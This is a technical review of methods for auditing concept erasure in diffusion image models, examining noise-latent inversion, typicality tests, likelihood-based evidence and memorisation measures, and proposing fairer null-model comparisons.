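Auditors might answer the worry about false positives by arguing that if the latent alone were responsible for the church, the erased model's internal activity wouldn't need to depend on the concept. Xiang and colleagues report that it does. They took models erased with ESD, which retrains a model not to draw a concept when the prompt names it, and collected 50 recovered latents for each of four concepts: tench, church, parachute and garbage truck. They plotted the latents with t-SNE, which tends to place similar items close together, and found no clear groups. When they fed the latents into the erased models and plotted the activity in the middle of each network, the four concepts formed separate clusters. They consider this consistent with the models still representing the concepts.

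But each concept had its own erased model. The church latents, for example, went into the model with churches erased. These models have different weights, so their activity might form four clusters even if they all received the same random noise, which would be easy to test.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a similar confound. Its probes use a language model's internal state to predict whether an experiment with that state will succeed, and states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control gives every state from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they detected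 more than position. The equivalent here would be to compare different concepts within one erased model.

Even if the clusters remain when a single network processes all four concepts, they could still come from the pictures. A parachute usually appears against open sky, a garbage truck on a street and a tench in someone's hands. A network that had learned only general features such as colour, texture and layout would respond differently to each. Even random weights may be enough in some cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe given the activity of a language model with random weights could predict, with some accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

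The lack of clusters among the latents doesn't show that the model supplied the structure. Two photographs of churches can differ at almost every pixel, so a plot of raw pixel values might not group them, even though both show a church. Averaging a network's features over the whole picture, as Xiang and colleagues did, makes it easier to see what the pictures have in common, and this could also work with a network that was never taught the concept.

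A fairer test would use pictures of churches and of similar buildings, such as castles, with matching skies and viewpoints. The auditor would invert all the pictures through both the model with churches erased and a model never taught about churches. They would then train a probe on each model's activity to tell the two kinds of building apart. If the probe does better on new pictures with the erased model than with the never-taught one, the erased model has probably kept some information specific to churches. To show that the model uses this information when generating images, the auditor would still need to intervene on its activity.

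## Whether the recovered noise latent looks like ordinary noise

Training a model without churches takes a lot of compute, so auditors have looked for less demanding ways to rule out trivial reconstructions. One is to count a picture as represented only if its noise latent could plausibly have been drawn at random. The model normally generates images from random noise, so a reconstruction from a latent that random sampling would never produce is poor evidence of what the model generates. Rusanovsky and colleagues included this condition in their erasure audit.

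### Where random noise falls

The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, where every number is zero, but a random draw of thousands of numbers almost never lands near it. Similarly, if a biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but the actual sequence will almost certainly have about 600 heads, because there are so many more sequences like that. Those sequences form the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. For high-dimensional Gaussian noise, the typical set is a thin shell around the centre.

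For a latent z made of D numbers, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more probable latents, is

NLL(z) = (D/2) · ln(2π) + ½ · ‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the norm, or length, of the array. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, D is 16,384 and the first term is always about 15,056. The squared norm of random noise averages 16,384, so the NLL averages about 23,248, with a standard deviation of about 90.5. The norm itself is about 128, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and about 99.5% of draws have a norm between 126 and 130.

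A latent can be too probable to look like ordinary noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues gave a model the caption "cat" and a single noise latent rescaled to norms from 0 to 180. At norm 0 the latent is all zeros, which has the lowest possible negative log-likelihood (NLL) but produced a poor picture, because the model had almost never received such an input in training. They therefore measure how far a latent's NLL is from that of random noise, in either direction.

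This rules out the crudest null model, a denoiser that always outputs zero. Its latents have a norm of about 9 and an NLL of about 15,100, which is 90 standard deviations below the average for noise.

### The relative distance

For each erased model in the audit, Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted pictures of the erased concept (the set E) and a reference set R of MS-COCO photographs without the concept. They then compared the NLLs of both sets with those of random noise N, using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how far one has to move the values in one collection to turn it into another. Their relative distance is

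d(E, R) = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N)

A value near 1 means that the latents of the erased concept look about as much like noise as the latents of everyday photographs do. A successful erasure should ideally give a high value. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the erased models, alongside those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Concept | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, original (dB) | Relative distance, erased | Relative distance, original |
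|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.05 to 34.32 | 34.21 | 0.54 to 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.33 to 32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77 to 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 to 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 to 29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05 to 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.71 to 28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78 to 2.17 | 2.06 |
| Van Gogh | 27.27 to 27.61 | 27.61 | 1.18 to 1.77 | 1.76 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that likely latents for the erased concepts still exist, because many erased models score much like the original. Erasure usually changed these two measurements very little, but without a null model, the comparison can't show that the measurements depend on what the model has learned about the concept.

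The relative distance seems to depend more on the set of pictures than on whether a concept has been erased. In the original model, from which nothing had been erased, it ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a value below 1 means a model has erased the words for a concept without forgetting the concept itself, but the original model scores below 1 for tench with the words intact.

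The PSNRs support the same conclusion. For tench, the original model and all seven erased models score the same 31.41 dB, even though their denoisers have different weights. The most likely reason is that the denoisers added almost no error, and the rest came from the autoencoder, which all eight models share.

The relative distance is also easy to misread, because the published figures appear to use squared distances. Rusanovsky and colleagues give an example in which noise has an NLL of 23,200, a reference set 24,900 and a hypothetical erased set 34,400, and they report a relative distance of 43. The erased set is 6.6 times as far from the noise as the reference set is, and 6.6 squared is about 43. The highest value in the table, 2.43, would then mean that the parachute latents were about 1.6 times as far from noise as the reference latents.

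Few of these latents would pass a strict test of whether they could have been drawn at random. Even the latents of everyday photographs that the original model can easily generate would fail. If the published distances are squared, the typical gap from noise in that model was about five standard deviations for the reference photographs and seven for the churches. In an extreme case, a model from which the method EraseDiff had removed nudity, the reference photographs had an average NLL of 24,900, about 18 standard deviations above that of noise, and the nude pictures averaged 24,400.

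### Several latents for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for multiple latents that produce the same picture. For each of five pictures per concept, they took the autoencoder latents of ten unrelated photographs, adjusted each over 3,000 steps until it decoded to the target picture, and then inverted it through the erased model. The resulting noise latents were far apart, but all regenerated something close to the target, at about 23 dB for churches and 30 dB for nudity. They suggest in the abstract that fully erasing a concept "may be intractable" because so many latents can produce it.

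The autoencoder is a simpler explanation, because its decoder turns many different arrays into nearly the same picture. The search for those arrays did not use the denoiser, and inversion gives each array its own noise latent, so ten different arrays lead to ten different latents in any model. For churches, the average cosine distance between latents (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) was 0.62 or 0.63 in every model, including the original.

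They also found that the latents for one picture lay at almost the same distance from the latent found by ordinary inversion, about 152 with a standard deviation of 2.7, as if on a sphere around it. But near-constant distances are normal in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Two independent draws of noise of this size are about 181 apart, give or take 1.

### The scrambled church

The audit included one picture that the model had presumably never learned to draw, the church photograph with its patches shuffled. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted this and the intact photograph through a model with churches erased. The latent of the intact photograph had an NLL of 23,050, and that of the scrambled version 23,890. In standard deviations from the average for noise, these are

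(23,050 − 23,248) / 90.5 ≈ −2.2

(23,890 − 23,248) / 90.5 ≈ 7.1

The corresponding norms are 126.4 and 132.9. About 3% of random draws have norms at least as far from the average as the first, but fewer than one in a hundred billion have norms as far from it as the second.

This looks like a success for the test, and Rusanovsky and colleagues use it to answer the worry that inversion is too powerful. The scrambled church had a less likely latent than the intact one and was reconstructed much less accurately, with a PSNR of 15 dB compared with 26.3 dB. They add that when a reconstruction differs this much from the original image, the latent's likelihood describes the reconstruction, not the original. An auditor should therefore consider likelihood and PSNR together.

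In another example, they generated a picture from a very unlikely latent and then inverted the picture. The inversion found a latent of reasonable likelihood, but that latent reproduced the picture at only 19.6 dB. An auditor who looked only at the latent would have accepted it, although it generates a noticeably different picture.

The scrambled church is only one picture, and its latent is 7.1 standard deviations from noise, about the typical distance for ordinary church pictures in the original model. Besides changing the subject, scrambling puts sharp edges where patches meet, which could make the latent longer and the autoencoder less accurate regardless of what the denoiser has learned. Encoding and decoding the scrambled picture without the denoiser would show how much of the 15 dB result was due to the autoencoder.

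The reference set contains only everyday photographs of things the original model had learned. The audit has no comparison set of coherent pictures of a concept the model was never taught, so we can't tell whether such pictures would have failed.

### One number out of 16,384

The NLL of a latent depends only on its norm. Any latent rescaled to a norm of 128 therefore gets the same NLL as ordinary noise, whatever pattern it contains. An auditor could skip the inversion and rescale the autoencoder latent of a church image. The test would accept it, although anyone who displayed the latent as an image could make out the church.

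A null model can pass the test in a similar way. Suppose a denoiser has learned only that its data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that its prediction is

ε(z, t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

This is the earlier Gaussian example with s = 1, in which no point moves at any noise level. With small enough steps, inversion and sampling both return the autoencoder latent of a church unchanged. If that latent has a norm near 128, the denoiser passes both parts of the audit, because the reconstruction is accurate and the recovered latent has ordinary likelihood. But when sampling starts from random noise, the denoiser produces only static.

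The norm is also a poor way to detect a systematic shift. Adding 10 to a random latent along some fixed direction raises its squared norm by about 100. The squared norm of noise has a standard deviation of 181, so this is a change of only 0.55 standard deviations, too small to notice. But ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, so a test that measured only that direction would find a shift of ten standard deviations.

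(Nor is the density of a latent the same as the density that the model assigns to the picture.)

### Latents of subjects that the dog model never learned

Zhu and colleagues made the comparison missing from the audit, but on a smaller model. They measured the noise latents that their dog model assigned to dogs and to the five subjects it had never learned. Each latent has 196,608 numbers, so ordinary noise has a norm of about 443. Two random draws are about 627 apart and almost exactly at right angles as seen from the centre. The norms in the table are estimated from the published distances and angles, because two points with norm r and an angle φ between them are r · √(2 − 2 cos φ) apart.

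| Pictures | Angle between two latents | Distance between two latents | Estimated norm | Classifier accuracy against dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise (in theory) | 90.0° | 627 | 443 | |
| Dogs | 89.7° | 607 | 431 | |
| Churches | 89.7° | 610 | 432 | 99% |
| Bedrooms | 89.8° | 611 | 433 | 99% |
| Human faces | 89.7° | 611 | 433 | 97% |
| Galaxies | 89.1° | 612 | 436 | 100% |
| Radiation fields | 87.6° | 609 | 440 | 100% |

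Zhu and colleagues take the angles and distances as support for their view that the latents of unfamiliar pictures are approximately Gaussian. The angles formed by three latents are consistent with this view, at 60° for every subject. Judging typicality by the norm, as in the erasure audit, is misleading, because we would conclude that the model represents radiation fields better than dogs. The dogs' latents are furthest from ordinary noise, about 18 standard deviations too short, and those of the radiation fields are closest, at about 5.

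These estimates are averages for one model, based on rounded angles, and they assume that Zhu and colleagues took the measurements at the final noise level, as they did for the classifier. Even so, an auditor could use the norm as evidence of knowledge only if familiar subjects scored better than unfamiliar ones, and in these estimates they score worse.

The strangest pictures are easier to detect from the angles. The angle between two random draws of this size has a standard deviation of only 0.13°, so 87.6° is about 18 standard deviations from 90°. The radiation fields and galaxies stand out on this measure, but churches, bedrooms and human faces don't, because their angles are within 0.1° of the dogs'.

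Zhu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell the latents of dogs from those of each other subject. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the latent by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. After training on 70% of the latents, the classifiers were right on 97% to 100% of the rest. They can succeed where the norm fails because they can detect a shift along a particular direction. The centres of the other groups were 26 to 61 away from the centre of the dogs' latents. Two sets of 1,000 random arrays would have centres about 20 apart by chance, so sampling error may account for part of some of the smaller gaps, but the classifiers' accuracy on new latents confirms a real difference.

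Latents from unfamiliar pictures can therefore look like noise by simple measures and still be easy to recognise. But the classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that it is detecting the model's lack of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the latents keep faint visible traces of the original pictures, and a classifier could probably use these to separate two subjects that the model knows equally well. Repeating the experiment on a model trained on both dogs and churches would test this. If the classifier still reaches 99%, it is responding to what the pictures look like.

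### Unusual latents from the model's own pictures

An auditor could at least treat an unusual latent as a sign that something was missing if familiar pictures always had ordinary latents. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this with pictures they generated themselves, so they knew the true latents. They generated 10,000 pictures from random noise with each of six diffusion models, then ran plain DDIM inversion with 100 steps and no extra guidance. Since every picture came from ordinary noise, a perfect inversion would have returned ordinary noise.

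The recovered latents often didn't look like ordinary noise. Within small patches, the 20 strongest correlations between values averaged about 0.04 for random noise and between 0.045 and 0.50 for the recovered latents, depending on the model. Noise has a variance of 1, but the variance of the recovered latents ranged from 0.98 for the best model down to 0.18 for the worst. For DiT, a model that generates images of ImageNet subjects, it averaged 0.89. With 4,096 numbers in each latent, that average puts the squared norm about five standard deviations below the value expected of noise, so a strict test of whether a latent is noise would reject typical pictures that DiT had just generated.

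The deviations depend on the content of the image. In smooth areas, such as a clear sky or a plain background, neighbouring values in the latent are too similar and too close to zero. For DiT, the standard deviation of the latent was 0.43 in smooth areas and 0.54 elsewhere. Staniszewski and colleagues attribute this to the first inversion steps, where the usual approximation is least accurate. In a run of 50 steps, the first five produced 60% of DiT's total error in smooth areas and 45% elsewhere. A parachute against an open sky could therefore have a more unusual latent than a crowded street, even if the model generates both equally well.

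They found a simple remedy, which is to replace the first inversion step or two with the random noising used in training. With DiT, replacing a single step out of 50 brought the correlations down from 0.16 to 0.04, the level of random noise, while the reconstruction error stayed at 0.05. With another model, Deepfloyd IF, the correlations fell from 0.64 to 0.06, again with no change in the error. The weights of the model were the same before and after, so an auditor could turn a suspicious latent into an ordinary one just by changing the procedure. (Using random noise for more of the inversion makes the reconstruction worse. With ten of the 50 steps, DiT's error tripled.)

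The same problem affects the erasure audit. Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated part of it with null-text inversion, which raised the published distance between the reference photographs and noise in the original model from about 210,000 to 622,000. If these are squared distances, the typical gap went from about five standard deviations to nearly nine. Their main method, ReNoise, is also sensitive to its settings. They used five refinements per step because ten made the NLL fall sharply and reduced the PSNR of the church from 26.3 to 16.9 dB. According to Staniszewski and colleagues, ReNoise also penalizes correlations in the latent to make it look more like noise.

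### Missing fine detail

The norm also doesn't measure how a latent's variation is divided between coarse and fine patterns. Ordinary noise contains equal amounts of every spatial frequency, from broad gradients to differences between neighbouring values. In *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) examined latents of two kinds of pictures with little fine detail: microscope images reduced in resolution and outline drawings of shoes. They found that the latents lacked high frequencies and kept a coarse imprint of the picture, which they call spectral collapse. When they used these latents to generate detailed pictures, the results were too smooth.

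Unfamiliarity probably isn't the cause, because the models treated the detailed and detail-poor pictures as separate categories, and inversion used each picture's own category label. The earlier Gaussian example, in which inversion divides each value by the standard deviation of the training data, suggests another explanation. If a category of pictures varies little in its fine detail, inversion has to magnify tiny differences to the size of ordinary noise, and a solver with finite steps can leave them close to zero.

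In a model trained only on sharp pictures, blur would have a similar effect even with a perfect solver. If a slight blur reduced a tenth of the values in a latent of 16,384 numbers to a tenth of their usual size, the squared norm would fall by about 1,600, or nine standard deviations. The picture would fail the typicality test because it was blurred, even though the model might be able to draw churches perfectly well. The sharp edges in the scrambled church would have the opposite effect, which fits its unusually long latent.

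Bourriez and colleagues scored how independent the parts of each latent were, with values near 1 for latents like ordinary noise. Standard inversion scored 0.97 on microscope images reduced 8-fold, 0.69 at 16-fold and 0.88 at 32-fold, so the problem doesn't grow steadily as detail disappears. At 16-fold, replacing the network with a transformer raised the score from 0.69 to 0.88, while a model that worked directly on pixels scored only 0.07. The size of the effect varies a great deal between systems, but the autoencoder can't be the root cause, because the pixel model doesn't have one.

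They disagree with Staniszewski and colleagues about the cause. They blame training the network to predict the noise, and found that training it to predict the clean picture instead made the latents more independent in about 90% of comparisons. Both explanations may be partly right, since the training target affects how large the errors in the early steps are. Either way, two models trained on the same pictures can give the same photograph latents that differ greatly in how typical they are.

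An auditor who uses a latent's resemblance to ordinary noise as evidence should therefore compare latents from images of subjects the model was taught with latents from images of subjects it wasn't. The two sets of images should have similar sharpness and similar amounts of plain background, and the comparison should cover the latents' correlations and spatial frequencies as well as their norms. If both groups have the same range of values on every measure, an ordinary-looking latent for a church image is no evidence that a model still has the concept of a church after erasure.

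## Whether the model assigns the image a high likelihood

In the erasure audit, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how probable each recovered noise latent is under the Gaussian from which sampling starts. The density the model assigns to the picture itself also depends on how much the sampler stretches or squeezes the space around the latent. High density is a more selective test than reconstruction, because even a model that can reconstruct every picture can't give them all a high density when the total has to integrate to 1. But density often depends more on how simple a picture is than on whether the model has learned about its subject, so it can also be a poor test of what the model has learned.

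### From the latent's density to the picture's

Write the probability-flow ODE as dz/dt = v(z, t). The log density of a picture x is then

log p(x) = log γ(z_T) + ∫₀ᵀ div v(z_t, t) dt

where γ is the standard Gaussian density and z_t is the path that inversion follows from x to the noise latent z_T. The divergence, div v, is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart, added up over all directions. If inversion spreads out the space around a picture, the model has packed a lot of probability into a small region there, and the picture's density is higher than its latent's.

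Leaving out the integral can make a denoiser that has learned nothing appear to assign an image a higher likelihood than one that has learned something about its data. For a church whose autoencoder latent has a norm of 128, the denoiser that always outputs zero gives a noise latent with a log density of about −15,100, which is 8,100 nats (units of natural logarithm) above ordinary noise. But inversion has shrunk the space to 0.068 of its size in each of 16,384 directions, so the integral is 16,384 × ln 0.068, or about −44,000, and the church's log density is about −59,100. A denoiser that has learned only that its data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 leaves the latent unchanged, so its integral is zero and the noise latent and the church both have a log density of about −23,200.

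Computing the divergence is expensive, since it takes roughly twice as much work as running the denoiser, according to Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. Researchers therefore often use a lower limit instead, the variational bound:

log p(x) ≥ C − ½ ∫₀ᵀ w(t) · E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖² dt

In this formula, z_t is the image mixed with fresh random noise ε, the weight w(t) depends only on the noise schedule, and C is nearly the same for every image. The integral is the training loss on one image, with different weights. Computing it requires no inversion, so solver errors can't affect it.

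The bound applies to the random sampler, while the exact formula applies to the deterministic one. With an imperfect denoiser, the two samplers have different densities, but the difference seems small. Karczewski and colleagues estimated both densities for 512 generated pictures from each of two CIFAR-10 models and found correlations of 0.996 and 0.999.

### House numbers that score above the training photographs

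People once expected to be able to detect unfamiliar images by their low likelihood under a model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, the normalizing flow that failed to reconstruct static. The table gives the average number of bits that an ideal code based on each model would use per pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

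| Training pictures | Test pictures | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.39 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.06 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 1.26 |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives pictures of house numbers a much higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, with 3,072 values in each picture. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model. However, a Glow trained on house numbers doesn't give the photographs a higher likelihood than new pictures of house numbers.

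"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" also splits the likelihood into two terms, the density of the latents and the change in volume. The house numbers' latents had a slightly lower density than those of the photographs, as one would hope, but the volume term more than made up for it. When Glow was retrained so that the volume term was the same for every picture, the house numbers still had a higher likelihood. Their latents must have had the higher density in that version, so neither term is a reliable sign of familiarity.

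### Blur, cartoons and blank backgrounds

Diffusion models have the same bias. Karczewski and colleagues looked for the pictures that a diffusion model gives the highest density. They ran ordinary sampling down to an intermediate noise level, then finished with the random sampler's equation without its random term. Removing that term pulls the picture towards regions of high density. The results were nearly blank when they switched at a high noise level, looked like cartoon drawings at a moderate level, and were blurry at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, they compared these pictures with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level, and none of the samples had a higher density.

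They also blurred photographs of faces and measured the likelihood again. Blurring always raised it, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 pictures, the model's log density had a 97% correlation with how small each picture's PNG file was. Six-sevenths of these pictures were blurred copies, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be among untouched photographs.

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trained a network to output an image's log density directly, using a diffusion-style loss. The network could score 50,000 pictures in 12 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the usual method. On small greyscale ImageNet pictures, the densities of the most and least likely test pictures differed by a factor of about 10^14,000. Pictures with small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest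 densities, and pictures full of dense texture had the lowest. Raising the contrast lowered the density, while changing the brightness had little effect. A plain grey square scored at the top of the scale and random static at the bottom.

The likelihoods a network assigns don't seem to depend much on which pictures it has seen. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 pictures, both networks gave nearly the same density to any given picture. This agreement is reassuring for anyone who wants a stable estimate, but less so for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model has learned.

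Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures by density under several kinds of model and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means an identical order. The ranking from Guth and colleagues' diffusion model had a correlation of 0.76 with simplicity as measured by JPEG file size, and 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels one at a time. They then retrained other models on only the most complex picture in the training set. The new rankings still had correlations with the rankings after full training of about 0.95 for iGPT, another pixel-by-pixel model, and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow. Even when trained on a single cluttered picture, these models assigned higher density to smooth pictures that they hadn't been trained on. They didn't repeat this experiment with a diffusion model.

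*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias for rectified flow, the newer approach behind FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The variational bound can also fail. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), the loss of DiT, the ImageNet model, was very poor at detecting close-up pictures of textures as unfamiliar but did reasonably well with wildlife photographs.

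Likelihood is still some evidence of familiarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a diffusion model's likelihoods correctly ranked unfamiliar protein families in eight of nine datasets. The exception was a dataset of simple interactions, which the model rated as familiar.

### Why sampling almost never returns the likeliest picture

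A picture can have a very high density and almost no chance of appearing. Suppose the texture in a set of pictures varies along 1,000 independent directions, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of a picture is then a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. A typical picture has a squared distance of about 1,000, so its log density is about 500 nats below the maximum. A perfectly flat picture, with no texture, is at the centre, where the density is highest. Its density is therefore about e^500, or 10^217, times that of a typical picture.

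Yet sampling will practically never produce an image near the centre, because the typical set lies well away from it and has far more volume. The chance of drawing an image with even less than half the usual squared distance from the centre is below one in 10⁴¹. Guth and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how their dataset can contain images of very different densities. Each textured image is far less likely, but there are so many more possible textured images that some appear in the dataset.

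Pictures of house numbers may get a high likelihood because they vary less than the training pictures. If unfamiliar pictures vary along the same 1,000 directions but only half as much, their squared distance from the mean averages 250 instead of 1,000, and their log density averages 375 nats higher than that of the training pictures.

Not everyone accepts this as the full explanation. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites work that attributes the result to errors in the learned density instead. The calculation shows that a correct density can be high where samples are rare, but a correct model of animals and vehicles might still give house numbers almost no density. The dispute makes little difference to an audit, since the auditor has to work with densities from real models.

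### The same picture in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem. One can store the same picture as pixel values, as JPEG coefficients or in encrypted form, and convert between them without losing anything. Converting changes the picture's density, because it stretches some regions of the space and squeezes others, but it shouldn't change whether the picture is unusual.

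In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser's likelihood is the density of the autoencoder latent, so a different autoencoder could change which of two photographs comes out as more likely, even with an ideal denoiser for each autoencoder. This is because density depends on how the data is encoded. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian is about 270,000 times higher at 0 than at 5. If we replace each number with its percentile, the share of draws that fall below it, the two values have the same density, because percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another conversion could give 5 a higher density than 0.

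### Correcting for complexity

If simplicity inflates the likelihood, an obvious remedy is to subtract it. One correction scores a picture by

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length in bits of the picture's compressed file. A high score means that the model describes the picture badly compared with an ordinary file compressor, which stands in for a model that knows about smoothness and edges but not about churches. The score depends on the choice of compressor, and Bomatter and colleagues point out that some kinds of data have no suitable one.

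The correction can separate two datasets better without removing the bias. Lu, Hao and Chen applied a JPEG-based version to Glow, and the corrected ranking still had a 0.96 correlation with JPEG-measured simplicity.

A typicality test like the one for latents can instead compare a picture's likelihood with the average for the training data. In the example with 1,000 texture directions, log densities have a standard deviation of about 22 nats, and the flat picture fails because its log density is 22 standard deviations above the average. Real photographs are harder to test this way because their densities vary widely in Guth and colleagues' results. The test has to accept a very broad range, and an unfamiliar picture of average complexity can easily fall inside it. Bomatter and colleagues found that typicality tests reduce the problem with house numbers but keep other biases that come from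 the likelihood.

Differences in sharpness can also make any such method look better than it is. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier detector, based on diffusion paths, that was tested on distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of celebrities. When its developers enlarged the smaller pictures to match the larger ones, which blurred them, the detector scored 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they shrank the larger pictures instead, it scored 0.502.

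Likelihood can also be computed from a network's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. In *Do Diffusion Models Know What They Don't Know in Representation Space?*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues trained a diffusion model on an image-recognition network's representations of ImageNet pictures. With representations from DINOv2, the likelihood separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average score of 0.93 on the same scale. With those from another network, MAE, the average was 0.64, and the score for wildlife photographs was 0.41, worse than guessing. This method may work well for checking whether a photograph resembles a dataset, but the likelihoods come from a new model trained for the purpose, so they can't show what an image generator has kept after erasure.

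### One picture, two models

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by comparing one picture's likelihood under two models instead of comparing two pictures under one model. A smooth sky raises the picture's density under both models, so most of its effect cancels. The choice of coordinates cancels completely, because changing coordinates multiplies the picture's density by the same factor under every model.

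A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly assigns a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. But a Glow model trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.06 bits per value, while the CIFAR-10 model needs 2.39, a difference of about 1,020 bits per picture. Comparing the two models on the same pictures therefore correctly identifies the one that has learned about house numbers.

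In an erasure audit, the natural comparison is between the original model and the erased one, which share an autoencoder:

Δ(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_erased(x)

This has a direct connection to the generation claim. If C is the set of all church pictures, then

P_erased(C) = P_original(C) · E[e^(−Δ(x))]

where the average is over church pictures sampled from the original model. Suppose the original draws a church one time in ten and Δ is 7 nats for every church. The erased model then draws a church about once in 11,000 tries.

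However, the average Δ can be badly misleading. If Δ is 7 for 99% of churches and 0 for the rest, the average is still about 7, but the erased model now draws a church about once in 900 tries, mostly from the 1% that the erasure missed. An auditor therefore has to look for the pictures with the lowest Δ as well as typical ones.

Such small differences are hard to measure. Seven nats is about 0.03% of a log density of −23,200. A gap of 100 nats between two models would be barely visible on Guth and colleagues' plots for images of the size they used. Using the same random noise for both models removes some of the error. The variational bound also falls short of the true value by an unknown amount, which erasure may change, so the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference between the true values.

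General damage to the model also raises Δ. If an erasure method makes the denoiser worse at fine detail, every picture with brickwork or foliage becomes less likely, whether or not it shows a church. To correct for this, the auditor should subtract the average Δ for unrelated pictures of similar complexity, such as castles and town halls. Δ also measures only what the erasure changed. If it is near zero for churches, the erased model is about as likely to draw them as the original was. This is not evidence that churches survived the erasure unless the original could draw them under the same prompt.

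### One picture, two captions

The same kind of subtraction works within a single model. The auditor compares log p(x | "a church") with log p(x | "a parachute") for the same picture. In practice, the auditor adds the same noise to the picture for both captions and checks which caption gives the more accurate noise prediction. Unlike the test that swaps captions during inversion, this comparison still works when the solver is perfect.

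*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) illustrates the effect of taking the caption into account. It ranks the pictures in each ImageNet category by a score that uses a weight, ω, to combine the model's density with and without the category label. Among pictures of hammerhead sharks, the highest-ranked have simple compositions when ω is low. As ω increases, more complex scenes with features characteristic of the category move up. The analysis is exploratory and shows only selected examples.

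Comparing an image's likelihood under different captions tests whether the model links a word to a picture. If erasure has made "a church" equivalent to "a photo", church pictures will be no more likely under the first caption than the second, even if the model still assigns them a high likelihood without a caption. The auditor would then need to compare their likelihood under an empty prompt with the original model's to find out whether erasure affected more than the word.

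### From one latent to a distribution of latents

Likelihood is the density at a single point, but the generation claim is about how often random noise leads to a close copy. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this more directly by looking for the broadest distribution of latents that reliably reproduces a picture, rather than for one latent that does.

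Their measure, InvMM, uses a Gaussian distribution q with its own mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each number in the latent. The sensitivity of q is the probability that a latent drawn from it generates a copy of the picture, as judged by a copy-detection network. InvMM is the smallest possible divergence between q and the standard Gaussian when the sensitivity is 1:

InvMM = min ½ · Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

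A low score means strong memorisation. If any random noise reproduces the image, q can be the standard Gaussian itself and the score is 0. An ordinary inversion gives one exact latent, so every σ_i is 0 and the score is infinite, no matter how good the reconstruction looks.

The score also puts a floor under the probability of generating the picture. If every latent from q produces a copy, random noise produces one with a probability of at least e^(−InvMM). A score of 5 guarantees at least one copy in about 150 tries. If q has to fix just 1,000 typical values to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is about 2,300 and the floor is 10^(−1,000), which guarantees nothing useful. (The floor is approximate in practice, because one can check only a limited number of draws from q.)

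Ma and colleagues compute the score as follows.

1. Start with q equal to the standard Gaussian.
2. Mix the picture with noise drawn from q, and measure how well the denoiser recovers the picture.
3. Adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce this error plus a penalty for moving away from the standard Gaussian. Weaken the penalty whenever the error stops improving, and otherwise strengthen it slowly.
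4. At intervals, draw latents from q and run DDIM sampling. Stop when the results count as copies, and report the divergence.
5. If this never happens, report an infinite score.

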